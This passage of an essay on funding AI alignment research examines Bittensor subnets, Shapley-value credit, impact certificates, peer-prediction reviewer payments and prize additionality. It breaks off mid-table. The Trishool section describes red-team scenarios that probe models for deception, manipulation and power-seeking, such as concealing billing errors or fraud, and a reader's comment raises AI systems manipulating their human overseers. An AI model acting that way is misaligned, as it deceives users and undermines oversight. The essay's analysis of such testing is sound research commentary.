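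A more basic drawback for alignment research is that Apex pays only for higher scores. Someone who studies why last week's winning vector worked, or shows that it has a harmful side effect, earns nothing. A foundation could fund that research separately, and the published entries would make the research easier.

Apex makes little use of the validators' judgement. Macrocosmos's system runs each entry in isolation and calculates a score, which the validators retrieve to determine the winner. Yuma Consensus can limit the influence of a validator that changes the score, but if Macrocosmos's score is wrong, every validator will agree on it. The published scoring code is a better safeguard, because outsiders can run it on the winning entries to check the result.

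### Trishool

Trishool, on subnet 23, pays for test scenarios. Miners write instructions for Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. One model in Petri plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another judges the tested model's behaviour. Trishool's stated targets are deception, sycophancy, manipulation, overconfidence and power-seeking. Validators run Petri on each submission, and the miner's score depends on the result.

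This gives miners a reason to look for situations Anthropic's staff did not think of. But Petri's judge can make mistakes, so a miner may earn as much for an instruction that makes a harmless model look deceptive as for one that exposes real deception. Paying miners to find faults also undervalues realistic scenarios in which the model behaves well, though a hospital that wants to know whether a model will conceal a billing error needs those results too.

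TAO Daily's *How Trishool Scales Anthropic’s Petri Framework through Bittensor* gives a fuller account, although the outlet covers the Bittensor industry and the article reads like promotion. It reports that 392 people took part in 32 challenges over ten weeks, and that validators also considered how realistic and useful each scenario was. The contributors spent more than 6,000 hours in total, or over 30 hours for each of the 200 scenarios that Trishool kept from the thousands they wrote.

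The article attributes the reduction to filters that removed about 40% of the candidates. But removing 40% of even 2,000 scenarios would leave 1,200, so Trishool must have discarded many more for another reason or counted the candidates differently at each stage.

The final set could still be useful. In about 130 scenarios, the model acts on its own with tools such as databases, and in the other 70 or so it has a long conversation. Some scenarios come in several versions that differ in one respect, such as how serious an employer's misconduct is. Comparing these versions could show, for example, that a model reports serious fraud but hides minor fraud, which neither result would show alone. Trishool has since turned to building a guard model, which would watch other AI systems and intervene before they do something harmful.

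### Aurelius's two designs

Aurelius, on subnet 37, began with an idea similar to Trishool's. Its *Protocol Architecture* describes miners who look for prompts that make a model give unsafe, biased or deceptive answers. Miners run each prompt, measure the answer with approved tools (such as a program that detects abusive language) and submit everything. Validators repeat the test and decide whether the failure is real and worth adding to a public dataset.

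A third body, the Tribunate, writes the scoring rules, approves the tools, oversees emissions and curates the dataset. Validators judge whether entries meet the rules, and can disagree with one another. The Tribunate therefore has much of the authority to define alignment, although Aurelius presents the protocol as an alternative to having a central authority do so. If the Tribunate's rules count a refusal to answer as safe, miners will have no reason to report a model that refuses reasonable requests.

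The project's second whitepaper changes the contest from finding faults in an existing model to building simulated worlds. In these worlds, several AI agents interact, remember what happened and face the consequences. Aurelius wants to record these interactions and train models on them. It compares the process to evolution, in which cooperation can emerge because it helps organisms survive.

| | First design | Second design |
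|---|---|---|
| What miners produce | Prompts that expose a fault, with the model's answers | Simulated environments and better models of how their worlds behave |
| What the network collects | Examples of misaligned behaviour | Records of agents' choices and their consequences |
| Main use | Auditing, interpretability and training | Training |
| How anyone can check it | Repeat the prompt on the same model | Train a model on the data and see how it behaves |

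The last difference matters most for a contest. A validator can repeat a prompt in seconds, but finding out whether a collection of simulated lives makes a model behave better requires a training run and then a test of alignment, and nobody has such a test. Aurelius asked researchers how to validate the data other than by benchmarking models trained on it. Until it has an answer, the subnet has to pay miners for something easier to measure, and they will optimize for that.

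The theory is also much more ambitious. Aurelius expects agents in its worlds to do best by following a principle called Dual Life Value, which apparently means valuing both one's own life and the lives of others. It claims that, in principle, it could align a model of any capability this way. But evolution produced parasites and cheats as well as cooperation. If miners adjust the rules of a world until kindness is the best strategy, a model trained on the results may learn to be kind only when kindness benefits it.

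### Stake and pay across the network

Lui and Sun analysed Bittensor's public records from March 2023 to February 2025, which included about 6.7 million daily observations of 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets then active. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may have an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the records.

In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held enough stake to outvote everyone else. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

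The 90% figure somewhat overstates the imbalance among judges, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who are paid for their work and have no say in the scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Validators also hold tokens on behalf of delegators, so a large stake may belong to many people, though a single validator controls how those tokens count. One person can also own several wallets, in which case control is more concentrated than the figures show.

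Lui and Sun then calculated correlations between pay and performance. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that one quantity gives almost no indication of the other.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

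Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor mostly rewards stake and only weakly rewards quality. That is plausible for validators, whose pay depends directly on their stake. It is less convincing for miners, because a miner's own stake does not appear in the payment formula they give. Miners who earn a lot of tokens and leave them staked will end up with large stakes, which would produce the same correlation between stake and pay.

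The measure of performance is also weak, because it reflects agreement among validators and not the quality of the work. Miners get a trust score based on how far validators agree about their work, and validators are judged by how closely their scores match the consensus. A miner who wrote an excellent but unusual test could get a low trust score. If every validator ran the same faulty scoring program, a miner who exploited the fault could get a high score. The study therefore shows only that Bittensor's pay is loosely related to agreement among validators. Nobody has compared pay on an alignment subnet with an independent assessment of the research.

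Lui and Sun also tested remedies on the past data. One paid miners partly according to their trust scores. In its extreme form, it raised the correlation between performance and reward by 0.36, which is unsurprising because the researchers also used trust scores to measure performance.

Another remedy targets collusion by limiting how much of a validator's stake counts. Lui and Sun recommend a cap at the 88th percentile of wallets' stakes. A majority coalition would then need about 20% of wallets instead of 1 or 2%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by dividing its tokens among many wallets, and the test on past data assumes nobody would. The cap would work much better if the network could tell which wallets have the same owner, but that is difficult when people can join anonymously.

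### Copied scores

A validator can earn money without examining any work by waiting for other validators' scores to appear on the blockchain and submitting the same ones. Its scores then match the consensus almost perfectly, so it earns about as much on its stake as a validator that paid to run the tests. If most validators did this, the consensus would depend on the few who still examined the entries.

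Paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus would probably encourage copying, because copying is the easiest way to agree. Lui and Sun suggest that it would discourage copying.

Under Bittensor's own countermeasure, commit-reveal, each validator submits encrypted scores that others can read only after a delay. A copier must then use old scores, which costs it money if the ranking has changed. This should work well in a contest that often has a new winner, but if the same miner leads for three weeks, last week's scores are as good as today's. A subnet could also plant a few entries whose quality it already knows and cut the pay of validators that misjudge them.

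All validators on Apex are supposed to get their scores from the same system, so copying is not really a separate problem there, and adding validators does not add independent checks.

### Copied entries

Miners can copy too, because Apex publishes entries for others to improve on. A rival could resubmit the winning code and claim the reward. Macrocosmos therefore hides each entry at first, for one day in most of its recent contests and two days in another. In many of these contests, a challenger must also beat the leader by more than 1%, so an exact copy does not win.

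Someone who copies an entry and improves it by 1.1% takes the whole reward, so the original author can be sure of earning it only for the short period before rivals see the code. Suppose a contest pays the equivalent of $500 a day and a new method costs $60,000 to develop. The author would need to stay ahead for 120 days to recover the cost, even if none of the reward were burned. Few people would take that risk, and many would instead spend an afternoon adjusting someone else's entry. A longer delay before the code is released would protect larger investments, but it would also keep useful methods from other researchers for longer.

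Trishool checks submissions for duplicates and, according to TAO Daily, also removes scenarios that describe much the same situation in different words. This is harder to evade than a search for identical text, but it can conflict with the aim of comparing versions that differ in one detail. The filter has to reject a copied fraud scenario with the names changed, but keep one in which a researcher has deliberately changed only the size of the fraud.

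In Aurelius's first design, each submission includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Validators can use it to confirm that they are testing what the miner submitted. It doesn't protect against a copier who changes one word, since the new version has a completely different hash. To detect such copies, validators would have to compare the text of the prompts.

### Open entry and the missing central judge

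Supporters of these subnets think that AI companies cannot test their own models widely enough. When Aurelius announced its first whitepaper on the LessWrong forum, it argued that only a few organisations write the tests and judge the answers, and that models become too closely fitted to those tests. It also blamed slow progress in alignment on the companies' conflicts of interest. A network open to anyone could bring in people no company would have hired.

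Trishool offers some support for this. TAO Daily reports that its contributors included people from healthcare, law, finance and cybersecurity, and someone who has handled medical records may well know how an AI could falsify them undetected. But Trishool did not need a cryptocurrency to attract such people. OpenAI's contest on Kaggle drew more than 600 submissions with ordinary prize money, and its volunteer judges had no stake in the result. Tokens may make it easier to pay people in many countries, but they also exclude anyone who does not want to deal with a cryptocurrency wallet or an uncertain price.

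Constant testing is a better argument. A conventional contest ends when the organiser pays the winner, even if the winning method fails a month later, whereas Apex can change a task and test the leaders again. When Macrocosmos revised its robot assembly contest, the leading entry's score fell from 0.490 to 0.213. The fall shows how much a score can depend on the details of a task, which a single final ranking would not have revealed. It does not prove that the entry had exploited the old version, because the new one was harder and weighted the steps differently.

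The claim that nobody is in charge is much weaker. Macrocosmos's system calculates the scores on Apex, Macrocosmos and Aurelius jointly chose the concept for each steering round, and the Tribunate sets the rules in Aurelius's first design. Some central control may be sensible, since someone has to correct a bad scoring rule quickly, but entrants then have to trust an organiser much as they do in an ordinary contest.

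A LessWrong reader raised a more fundamental objection, asking whether people could keep giving the feedback they intended if the AI systems trying to break models became good enough to manipulate people too. If not, the reader argued, Aurelius would have moved "from the ai alignment problem to the aurelius alignment problem". The reader agreed that an ideal system would be decentralised, but thought that securing one against such adversaries was a large part of the difficulty.

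Aurelius replied that miners compete against misaligned models, not against validators, and that validators would reward whatever the protocol defined as valuable. It then asked the forum how to define "valuable". This does not answer the objection, because an entrant who can manipulate whoever writes the definition can also manipulate what the network pays for. The danger is less immediate while the entrants are people looking for faults in today's models. But Aurelius claims its later design could align models of any capability, and the objection applies fully to that design.

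### What outside researchers have used

Trishool has the clearest claim to have produced something for researchers outside Bittensor. It offered its 200 scenarios to Petri through a pull request, which anyone can open to propose a change to open-source software. TAO Daily calls this the largest external contribution to the tool, but it is unclear whether Anthropic accepted the pull request or uses the scenarios in its own audits.

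The steering contest has ended, but no analysis of its results has been published. Before the launch, TAO Daily reported that the founders of Aurelius and Macrocosmos had both scored around 20% with the help of an AI coding tool, and expected miners to do far better within a day. Neither organisation appears to have announced how well the miners did. Under the rules, each scored entry left a vector and a file with the steered model's answer to every prompt. An outside researcher could still use these to test whether the best vectors work on new prompts, and to compare them with the simple difference between average activations that Macrocosmos recommended as a starting point.

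There is no public evidence that Aurelius has built its planned tool for translating activations into English, or that anyone outside the project has trained a model on the data from either of its designs.

Trishool's scenarios would be the easiest of these outputs to check. Petri came with 111 scenarios, so a researcher could run both sets on several models. Reviewers could then judge whether the faults were real, without knowing which set each conversation came from, and the researcher could count the kinds of fault that appeared only with Trishool's scenarios.

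## Dividing credit among contributors

On Apex, someone who improves a published entry by slightly more than 1% can take the whole reward, while the person who wrote most of the code gets nothing more. Any prize that goes only to the final winner can have this effect. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on shared tools such as TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering a model's activations. Manifund, which raises and distributes money for charitable projects, called it the top package for mechanistic interpretability in a review of 2023. If a team used TransformerLens to win a $100,000 auditing prize, its maintainer would not get a share.

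Suppose a tool costs $50,000 to build, and anyone who has it can win a $100,000 prize with another $5,000 of work. If the builder publishes the tool, a rival may finish first and make $95,000 while the builder loses $50,000, so everyone would rather wait for someone else to build it.

Such a prize also pays nothing for failed attempts, even useful ones. Kruger's correction to his mistaken answers in the Jane Street contest, for example, could save weeks of work for anyone still looking for the triggers in models 2 and 3. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results and "promising failures", but someone would still have to decide how much each is worth.

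### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

One way to measure a person's contribution is leave-one-out credit, which is the value of everyone's work together minus the value of the work without that person.

Suppose A's tool finds the planted fault in 20 of 100 models. B's program, which interprets the tool's output, finds none by itself, but together they find all 100. Without A, the total falls to 0, so A's credit is 100. Without B, it falls to 20, so B's credit is 80. The credits add up to 180, so a funder who had budgeted $1,000 for each of the 100 faults would owe $180,000.

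Leave-one-out credit can also be too low. If A and B had each written a program that finds all 100 faults, removing either program would not change the number of faults found, so both would get zero credit.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the amount a contributor adds to the total when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order. The contributors' Shapley values always sum to exactly the total.

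| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins, then B | 20 | 80 |
| B joins, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

For *n* contributors, with *v*(*S*) as the value that a group *S* can achieve, contributor *i* gets

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. If A and B have written identical programs, each gets 50.

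### What a funder would need to know

Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the value of every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors can form 1,023 groups, and 20 can form more than a million. A funder can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join, but still has to know what each group in the sample would have achieved.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) explains how researchers value a training example by how much it improves a model, on average, when they add it to random subsets of the data. A funder could value auditing tools in a similar way by giving an AI agent different combinations of them. In *AuditBench*, the best tool would get credit for the 22.5 percentage points it added to the agent's success rate, while the honesty direction would get negative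 credit because it lowered the rate.

It is much harder to tell what would have happened without a particular idea. If B read A's paper two years ago, even B may not know whether they would have had the same idea anyway.

The funder also has to decide who counts as a contributor. Suppose A's and B's programs work only on a model whose weights C has published. If the funder counts C as a contributor, A's share falls from 60 to about 37 and B's from 40 to about 27, while C gets about 37. But C may have published the weights for commercial reasons and need no reward.

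Whether a useful negative result gets credit depends on what the funder measures. Suppose A reports that an approach fails, which saves B $20,000 in developing a tool. If the funder counts only the faults the finished tool finds, A gets nothing under either method, because the tool would have worked just as well without the report. If the funder counts savings, A's leave-one-out credit is $20,000. A's Shapley value is $10,000, since the report saves nothing if A joins before B. If ten teams each saved $20,000, A's Shapley value would be $100,000. But funders rarely hear about experiments people decided not to run.

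### Splitting into several identities

A contributor can sometimes increase its Shapley value by using several names. Suppose B splits its program into two halves that work only together and releases them under different names. The 80 extra faults now depend on three contributors instead of two, so each gets a third of the credit for them. B controls two of the three, so its total rises from 40 to about 53. With ten names, B would get about 73.

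A team can also gain credit by entering its program more than once. If two teams write identical programs, each gets half the credit, but if one of them enters a second copy under another name, that team gets two-thirds.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by using false names. However, using false names can also reduce a player's share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a voting game in which a player's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if it splits into two identities, but falls to 1/6 if it splits into five.

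One remedy is to group nearly identical submissions and value each group as a single contribution. In Burnat and Davidson's experiments with artificial data, contributors who submitted copies under false names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Grouping would not detect B's two halves, because they have nothing in common. A funder could check identities or charge a fee for each name. At $1,000 per fault, a second name earns B about $13,300, but a tenth adds only about $700, so even a modest fee would limit the number of names.

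Even with identity checks, the funder needs a rule for teams before anyone enters. If B is really two people who each wrote half the program, they could register separately without lying and get 53 instead of 40.

### Certificates of impact

Retroactive funding is payment for past work after its value has become clearer. Harms's awards for existing alignment research are one example. Christiano proposed a way for investors to share in such payments. Anyone who does something good could issue a certificate of impact for it and sell all or part of the certificate. Funders who use the system treat owning a certificate as equivalent to having done the work themselves, so they should pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the work happen.

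Suppose a researcher needs $60,000 for a project and sells an investor 80% of its certificate for that amount. If a foundation later buys the whole certificate for $300,000, the investor gets $240,000 and the researcher gets $60,000. If the project is worthless, the investor loses the $60,000. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 25%. Such sales would help researchers without savings, who would no longer have to wait for a prize.

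Certificates do not solve the problem of dividing credit. In the example of A and B, a funder that would pay $1,000 per fault should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for A's certificate and $80,000 for B's. These are their leave-one-out credits, or what each contribution is worth if the other already exists. To avoid paying $180,000 for work worth $100,000, the funder would have to value the certificates together or persuade A and B to issue one jointly and agree on their shares.

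A funder could also buy a certificate for a failed experiment that saved others time. Investors choose projects before anyone knows the result, so unless they expect funders to buy useful failures, they will prefer projects likely to succeed.

### Schemes that people have tried

The blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets tested certificates in 2023 on projects related to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that they promised at least $20,000 in retroactive grants and that investors backed 18 projects. Five judges assessed the results about six months later. Some projects had collapsed and lost their investors all their money, while others were worth far more than the investors had expected. Manifund, which grew out of this test, later reported totals of $30,000 and 20 projects.

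The judges found unfinished work hard to value. Astral Codex Ten published an exchange in which one participant thought it ludicrous to say that a project was certainly worth $50,000, but fairly reasonable to give it a 5% chance of being worth $1 million, even though the average value is the same. The participant also pointed out that this estimate relied mostly on what the project might achieve later, while the judges were supposed to reward results.

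Manifund then offered certificates to entrants in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest on AI risk. An entrant could sell part of any future winnings and be sure of some money even if the essay lost. Only five essays took part, and none won. Manifund rated the experiment 2 out of 10. The investors' money arrived too late to affect the research because the entrants had already written their essays. In 2023, Manifund sent $45,000 to projects through certificates and about $2 million through grants.

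In a later Manifund market, investors chose among projects that had applied to Astral Codex Ten's 2024 grants programme but had not received a direct grant. Manifund recruited five retroactive funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and planned for them to award prizes a year later. Together the five gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but that was their whole budget, not the amount they had promised for certificates.

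Another project, Impact Markets, tried for about two years to pay for work in hindsight. One of its founders wrote in a comment on *Retroactive funding for alignment* that it could not find any retroactive funders after FTX collapsed. The project became the AI Safety GiveWiki, which recommends projects to donors. GiveWiki combined records of donations by more than 200 people with retroactive evaluations of projects. About 50 donors with a combined budget of $614,401 wanted to use its recommendations. The organisers said that anyone who helped improve the recommendations by registering their own donations might redirect some of that money, though probably less than 10%.

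*What happened to impact markets*, Manifund's 2026 retrospective, concludes that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out". Certificates were too complicated for the sums involved, and few people had the skill and time to invest well. When Manifund proposed a session on the subject at a conference where Christiano was speaking, nobody signed up. Manifund now suggests that many projects could simply be companies. Early funders would own shares, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work. Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate charitable funding on a large scale, and it plans to demonstrate them with imaginary money.

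*When you donate can matter more than where* gives an example of such a calculation. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raised $599,700 in 2023. Some of its staff later helped found Resolution, another AI safety organisation, which received $160 million in 2026. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for that funding, and its early donors had been investing in a startup, they would have made a 53-fold return. Manifund's $143,000 contribution would be worth $7.6 million.

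The 20% is a guess. If Timaeus deserved 5%, the return would be about 13-fold, and if it deserved half, about 133-fold. The calculation also treats the money Resolution raised as the value of its research. A group that showed a popular research programme to be a dead end might save the field millions but get no credit under this method, because no successor would raise money based on that result.

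### Judging each year ten times

A comment on Delaney's essay proposes a "Rolling Hindsight prize" made up of a hundred awards of $10 million. A new jury would judge each year's contributions in each of the following ten years. If the first contribution year were 2027, the first award would be in 2028. The annual total would rise to $100 million in 2037 as more contribution years became eligible, then fall until the last award in 2046.

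A jury could divide its $10 million among several projects, so a tool and the discovery that depended on it could both win. A project that received half the award from each of three juries would get $15 million. The jurors would still have to decide the shares, and might use Shapley's reasoning or just their own judgement. According to the comment, the choice of jurors is therefore crucial, and they should describe in advance what they would count.

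Repeated judging gives a negative result more chances to win a prize. Suppose a team reports in 2027 that a popular method for detecting deception does not work. The 2028 jury may not believe the report, but other researchers may have confirmed it by 2033. However, if everyone believes the report immediately and abandons the method, later juries may not realise how much effort the report saved.

Another comment on Delaney's essay suggests a simpler "Nobel prize for ai safety", with a trusted panel choosing the best work of each year and prestige as the main reward. That would cost far less, but the panel could not correct its mistakes unless it reconsidered earlier years.

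### Paying reviewers without ground truth

A funder that relies on judges wants them to read carefully and report honestly, even if it cannot check their answers. The simplest approach is to pay two judges when they agree, but this gives a judge who finds a fault that others usually miss a reason to keep quiet. Peer prediction addresses this by paying each judge according to how well their report predicts another judge's report.

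Suppose five in eight submitted results are sound, and a careful reviewer approves 90% of the sound results and 50% of the flawed ones. A reviewer who thinks a result is sound should expect an 80% chance that another careful reviewer will agree. A reviewer who thinks it is flawed should still expect a 60% chance that the other will call it sound. If the sponsor paid for agreement alone, the second reviewer would earn more on average by lying and calling the result sound.

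With peer prediction, the sponsor turns each report into a forecast. "Sound" becomes a forecast of *q* = 0.8 that the other reviewer will say "sound", and "flawed" becomes *q* = 0.6. The sponsor then pays

$100 × [1 − (*o* − *q*)²],

where *o* is 1 if the other reviewer says "sound" and 0 otherwise. If the other reviewer is honest, the average payments are:

| Reviewer's real opinion | Says "sound" | Says "flawed" |
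|---|---|---|
| Sound | $84 | $80 |
| Flawed | $72 | $76 |

Honesty pays better in both cases. But the sponsor has to know the probabilities in advance, which would be difficult for a new kind of research.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each reviewer for an opinion and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores

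ln(*x*/*y*),

where *x* is the share of reviewers who gave it and *y* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Answers that are more common than people expected therefore score well. Reviewers also get a score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 100 reviewers who start with the same beliefs assess a flawed result. Fifty call it flawed and predict that 40% of reviewers will do so, while the other 50 call it sound and predict that only 20% will call it flawed. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 28%, but the actual share is 50%, so "flawed" scores 0.57. "Sound" scores −0.33 because fewer reviewers chose it than predicted. A reviewer who believes a result is flawed cannot be sure, but will average 0.24 by saying so and −0.21 by calling it sound.

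Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) write in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's method needs an unlimited number of reviewers to guarantee that each does best by being honest when the others are honest. Few interpretability papers have even ten qualified reviewers. A later version for small groups takes one reviewer's prediction, adjusts it up or down according to a second reviewer's opinion, and scores the result against a third's.

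### Collusion and shared errors

Both methods reward honesty only if the other reviewers are honest. In the peer prediction example, honest reviewers earn $82 on average. If they agree to call everything "sound", they earn $96 each without reading anything. A reviewer who breaks the agreement by reporting a real fault gets only $84. With a different formula, the most profitable lie could be to call everything faulty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that reviewers who reject every draft can earn at least as much as honest ones.

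The Bayesian truth serum does not prevent collusion either. If it gives equal weight to opinions and predictions, the reviewers' scores add up to zero, whatever they report. Reviewers who all write "sound" and predict that everyone else will do the same each score zero. Honest reviewers average the same score but have to read the work first.

*TrueReview* (2016) explains why no formula based only on reviewers' reports can fully solve this. Reviewers could agree to assess a paper as if it were a different one, and the pattern of their answers would look just as informative. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) proposes a more elaborate payment scheme, but the scheme cannot guarantee that reviewers earn more in total by being fully honest than by doing anything else.

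Reviewers can base their scores on the same superficial signals without conspiring. Gao and colleagues point out that students who grade one another's essays can all easily see the length and the number of grammatical mistakes. If they expect others to grade on that basis, they can earn well by doing the same. Alignment reviewers could similarly rely on an author's reputation. Validators in Bittensor's subnets who earn more by matching the consensus have a similar incentive.

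Honest reviewers can also share an error. Suppose a faulty test makes a useless auditing tool look reliable, and 98 of 100 reviewers trust the test. Under peer prediction, if the two who notice the fault answer "flawed", each will probably be paired with someone who missed it and get $84 instead of the $96 for answering "sound". Under the Bayesian truth serum, if the reviewers' predictions had a geometric mean of 5% for "flawed", the two would each score −0.92 for their opinion.

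Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with those of trusted evaluators and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful reviewers agree with the trusted evaluator 80% of the time and careless ones 50%, and careful reading takes effort that a reviewer values at $20. With a $400 bonus for agreement, the sponsor has to check only one report in six to make careful reading worthwhile. The researchers prove that this scheme needs fewer checks than one that adds peer prediction, provided the peer prediction method meets a condition that every applicable method they knew of satisfies. Some of the researchers had already used the scheme successfully in a large class over three years.

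Peer prediction pays for reviews of research, so whether a negative result gets credit depends on what the sponsor asks reviewers. Kruger's correction gets nothing if they are asked which entry found the trigger, but if they are asked whether an entry would save other people time, honest reviewers could agree that the correction would. A report that a popular method fails is harder to credit, because reviewers who still trust the method will tend to reject it and be paid for agreeing with one another. To catch this, the sponsor could have a trusted researcher repeat some of the failed experiments and use the results as its spot checks.

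## Whether prize money adds research or redirects it

Even a fairly divided prize does little for a funder if the recipients would have done the same work anyway. Additionality is the part of the rewarded work that nobody would have done without the reward. Suppose a foundation pays $10,000 each for ten alignment papers, and eight of the authors would have written theirs anyway. The foundation has spent $100,000 to get two additional papers, or $50,000 for each.

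A contest can attract extra hours from alignment researchers, bring in people from other fields, or draw researchers away from other alignment problems. An organiser cannot tell these effects apart just by counting entries. Suppose a contest on detecting deception attracts 1,000 hours of work, of which 200 are extra hours from alignment researchers, 300 come from newcomers, and 500 would otherwise have gone to other alignment problems. The field gains 500 hours, but if the redirected hours would have been twice as useful on those other problems, the contest has no net benefit.

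Rethink Priorities estimated that a large alignment prize might attract 175,000 hours of work, and treated all of them as additional. It also quoted a researcher, Marie Buhl, who thought a large proportion of entrants would have to be new to alignment, because otherwise the prize would just redirect existing work. If half the hours came from people already in the field, a $100 million prize would cost about $1,140 per additional hour instead of $570.

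The same study reports that contests run by the Center for AI Safety drew more participants when the topic was part of mainstream machine learning. It therefore suggests offering a very large prize for a problem only after a well-cited paper has formalised it. That would probably attract more entries, but the people who find it easiest to enter may already be working on something similar.

### The dispute over the AI Alignment Prize

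In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to Everitt and Hutter's paper on the sources of misalignment. One reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and already under way, so rewarding it produced no additional research.

A commenter who wrote as the funder replied that refusing to pay for work that would have been done anyway would just leave the money with the funder instead of an alignment researcher. The commenter wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. Limiting prizes to additional work would also push every winner to claim that the prize had made a difference, and judges would struggle to tell which claims were true. Another reader added that if the aim was to make alignment research more prestigious, people had to trust that the prize went to the most useful work, whatever had prompted it.

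The critic accepted that it is hard to select for research that wouldn't have happened without the prize, but thought this paper was far from a borderline case. One of the organisers replied that no rule made this distinction, and asked how anyone could word one that did.

The argument resumed when the prize closed. One reader had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners seemed to be established people who would have done their work anyway. Another thought that paying such people was wasteful in itself but could change what others did later. This reader argued that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, few newcomers will be able to compete with them, and those newcomers might need to see more than a year of regular prizes before they trusted the money enough to prepare. The same reader wanted organisers to promise in advance to keep awarding prizes, so that people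 would start on ideas that take six months to develop.

The AI Alignment Prize did not test that theory, because it lasted little more than a year and the organisers announced each new round only after the previous one ended. Entries fell, but nobody could count on a later round.

Vanessa Kosoy thought she would probably not have written her winning essay without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. Alexander Turner developed his first idea for limiting side effects over a few months, at perhaps five to ten hours a week, alongside other research and coursework. He also used it in an application to an alignment research group and in a statistics project, so he had other reasons to work on it. When Abram Demski criticised the idea, Turner spent about 13 hours finding and writing up an answer. Another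 participant considered writing more for the prize but never did. Kosoy's essay is the only clear case of additional work among these, and she might have written it eventually without the prize.

One reader suggested splitting the prize in two. A conventional award would raise the field's prestige, while a second prize would stay open all year and deduct any salary, grant or other prize the winner had already received for the work. If the second prize were $20,000, a researcher with a $60,000 grant for the project would get nothing and an unpaid student would get the full amount. Judges would not have to guess what anyone would have done without the prize. But lack of funding is only a rough guide to whether a prize adds research, since an unpaid student may be as committed to a project as someone with a salary.

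Another commenter concluded that the money would do more good bringing people into the field, perhaps through a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, because beginners need gradual rewards. Others doubted that money would produce many more mentors. The researchers qualified to mentor were already short of time, and mentoring would leave them less of it for research.

### Drawing researchers towards a less useful question

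A prize can produce work that would not otherwise exist and still leave the field worse off. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks) would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. One critic feared that the contest would lead people who might have looked for solutions to make forecasts instead.

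The critic's argument relied on alignment researchers already being strongly motivated. If rewards are spread fairly evenly across problems, people tend to work on whatever they think matters most. A large reward for one problem can override that judgement. The critic preferred to let researchers follow their own views in a young field where nobody agrees on what is most important.

The critic also argued that forecasting could help only to a limited extent, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one part of a program cannot save more time than that part takes. If forecasting makes up 10% of the work needed to make AI safe, even instant and perfect forecasts would save only 10% of the work. The critic expected the most useful forecasts to come early, and research on solutions to keep producing useful ideas for longer.

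A reader replied that better forecasts would be very valuable to this particular funder, because it might spend almost all its money on AI if it learned that the risk was much higher than it had thought. The critic agreed that the details of a particular case would usually outweigh the general argument. The fund collapsed with FTX later that year, before it could act on what it learned.

Rethink Priorities raises a similar concern that prizes for engineering problems could draw researchers' time away from theory. Organisers prefer engineering problems because success is easier to judge, so prizes will tend to pull researchers towards problems that are easy to score. A sponsor could reduce this risk by asking likely entrants what they would otherwise work on, and choosing another question if that work sounded more useful than the one it had planned.

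### A century of agricultural prizes

Entrants' spending does not measure how much work a prize adds. According to Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 26 teams spent a total of more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, but some might have built spacecraft anyway. To isolate a prize's effect, researchers need to study many prizes and have a reason to think the sponsor did not simply choose fields that were already growing.

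Brunt and colleagues found such a case in the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939, the Society gave 1,986 awards to machines and implements, from 15,032 entries. It usually announced its prizes a year before each annual show. Its engineers tested the entries, for example by using reaping machines on a working farm at harvest. The cash covered, on average, only about a third of the price of one of the winner's machines, but manufacturers could advertise that they had won.

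From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes on a three-year schedule. It covered tillage and drainage one year, the cultivation and harvesting of crops the next, and the preparation of crops and animal feed in the third. It had fixed the schedule in advance, so it could not direct prizes to whichever technology was advancing fastest. If patents in a category rose when its turn came, the prizes were a likely cause.

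The researchers compared prizes with the numbers of entries, patents, and patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that those patents were valuable. The table shows the estimated increases.

| | Doubling the prize money | One more medal | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
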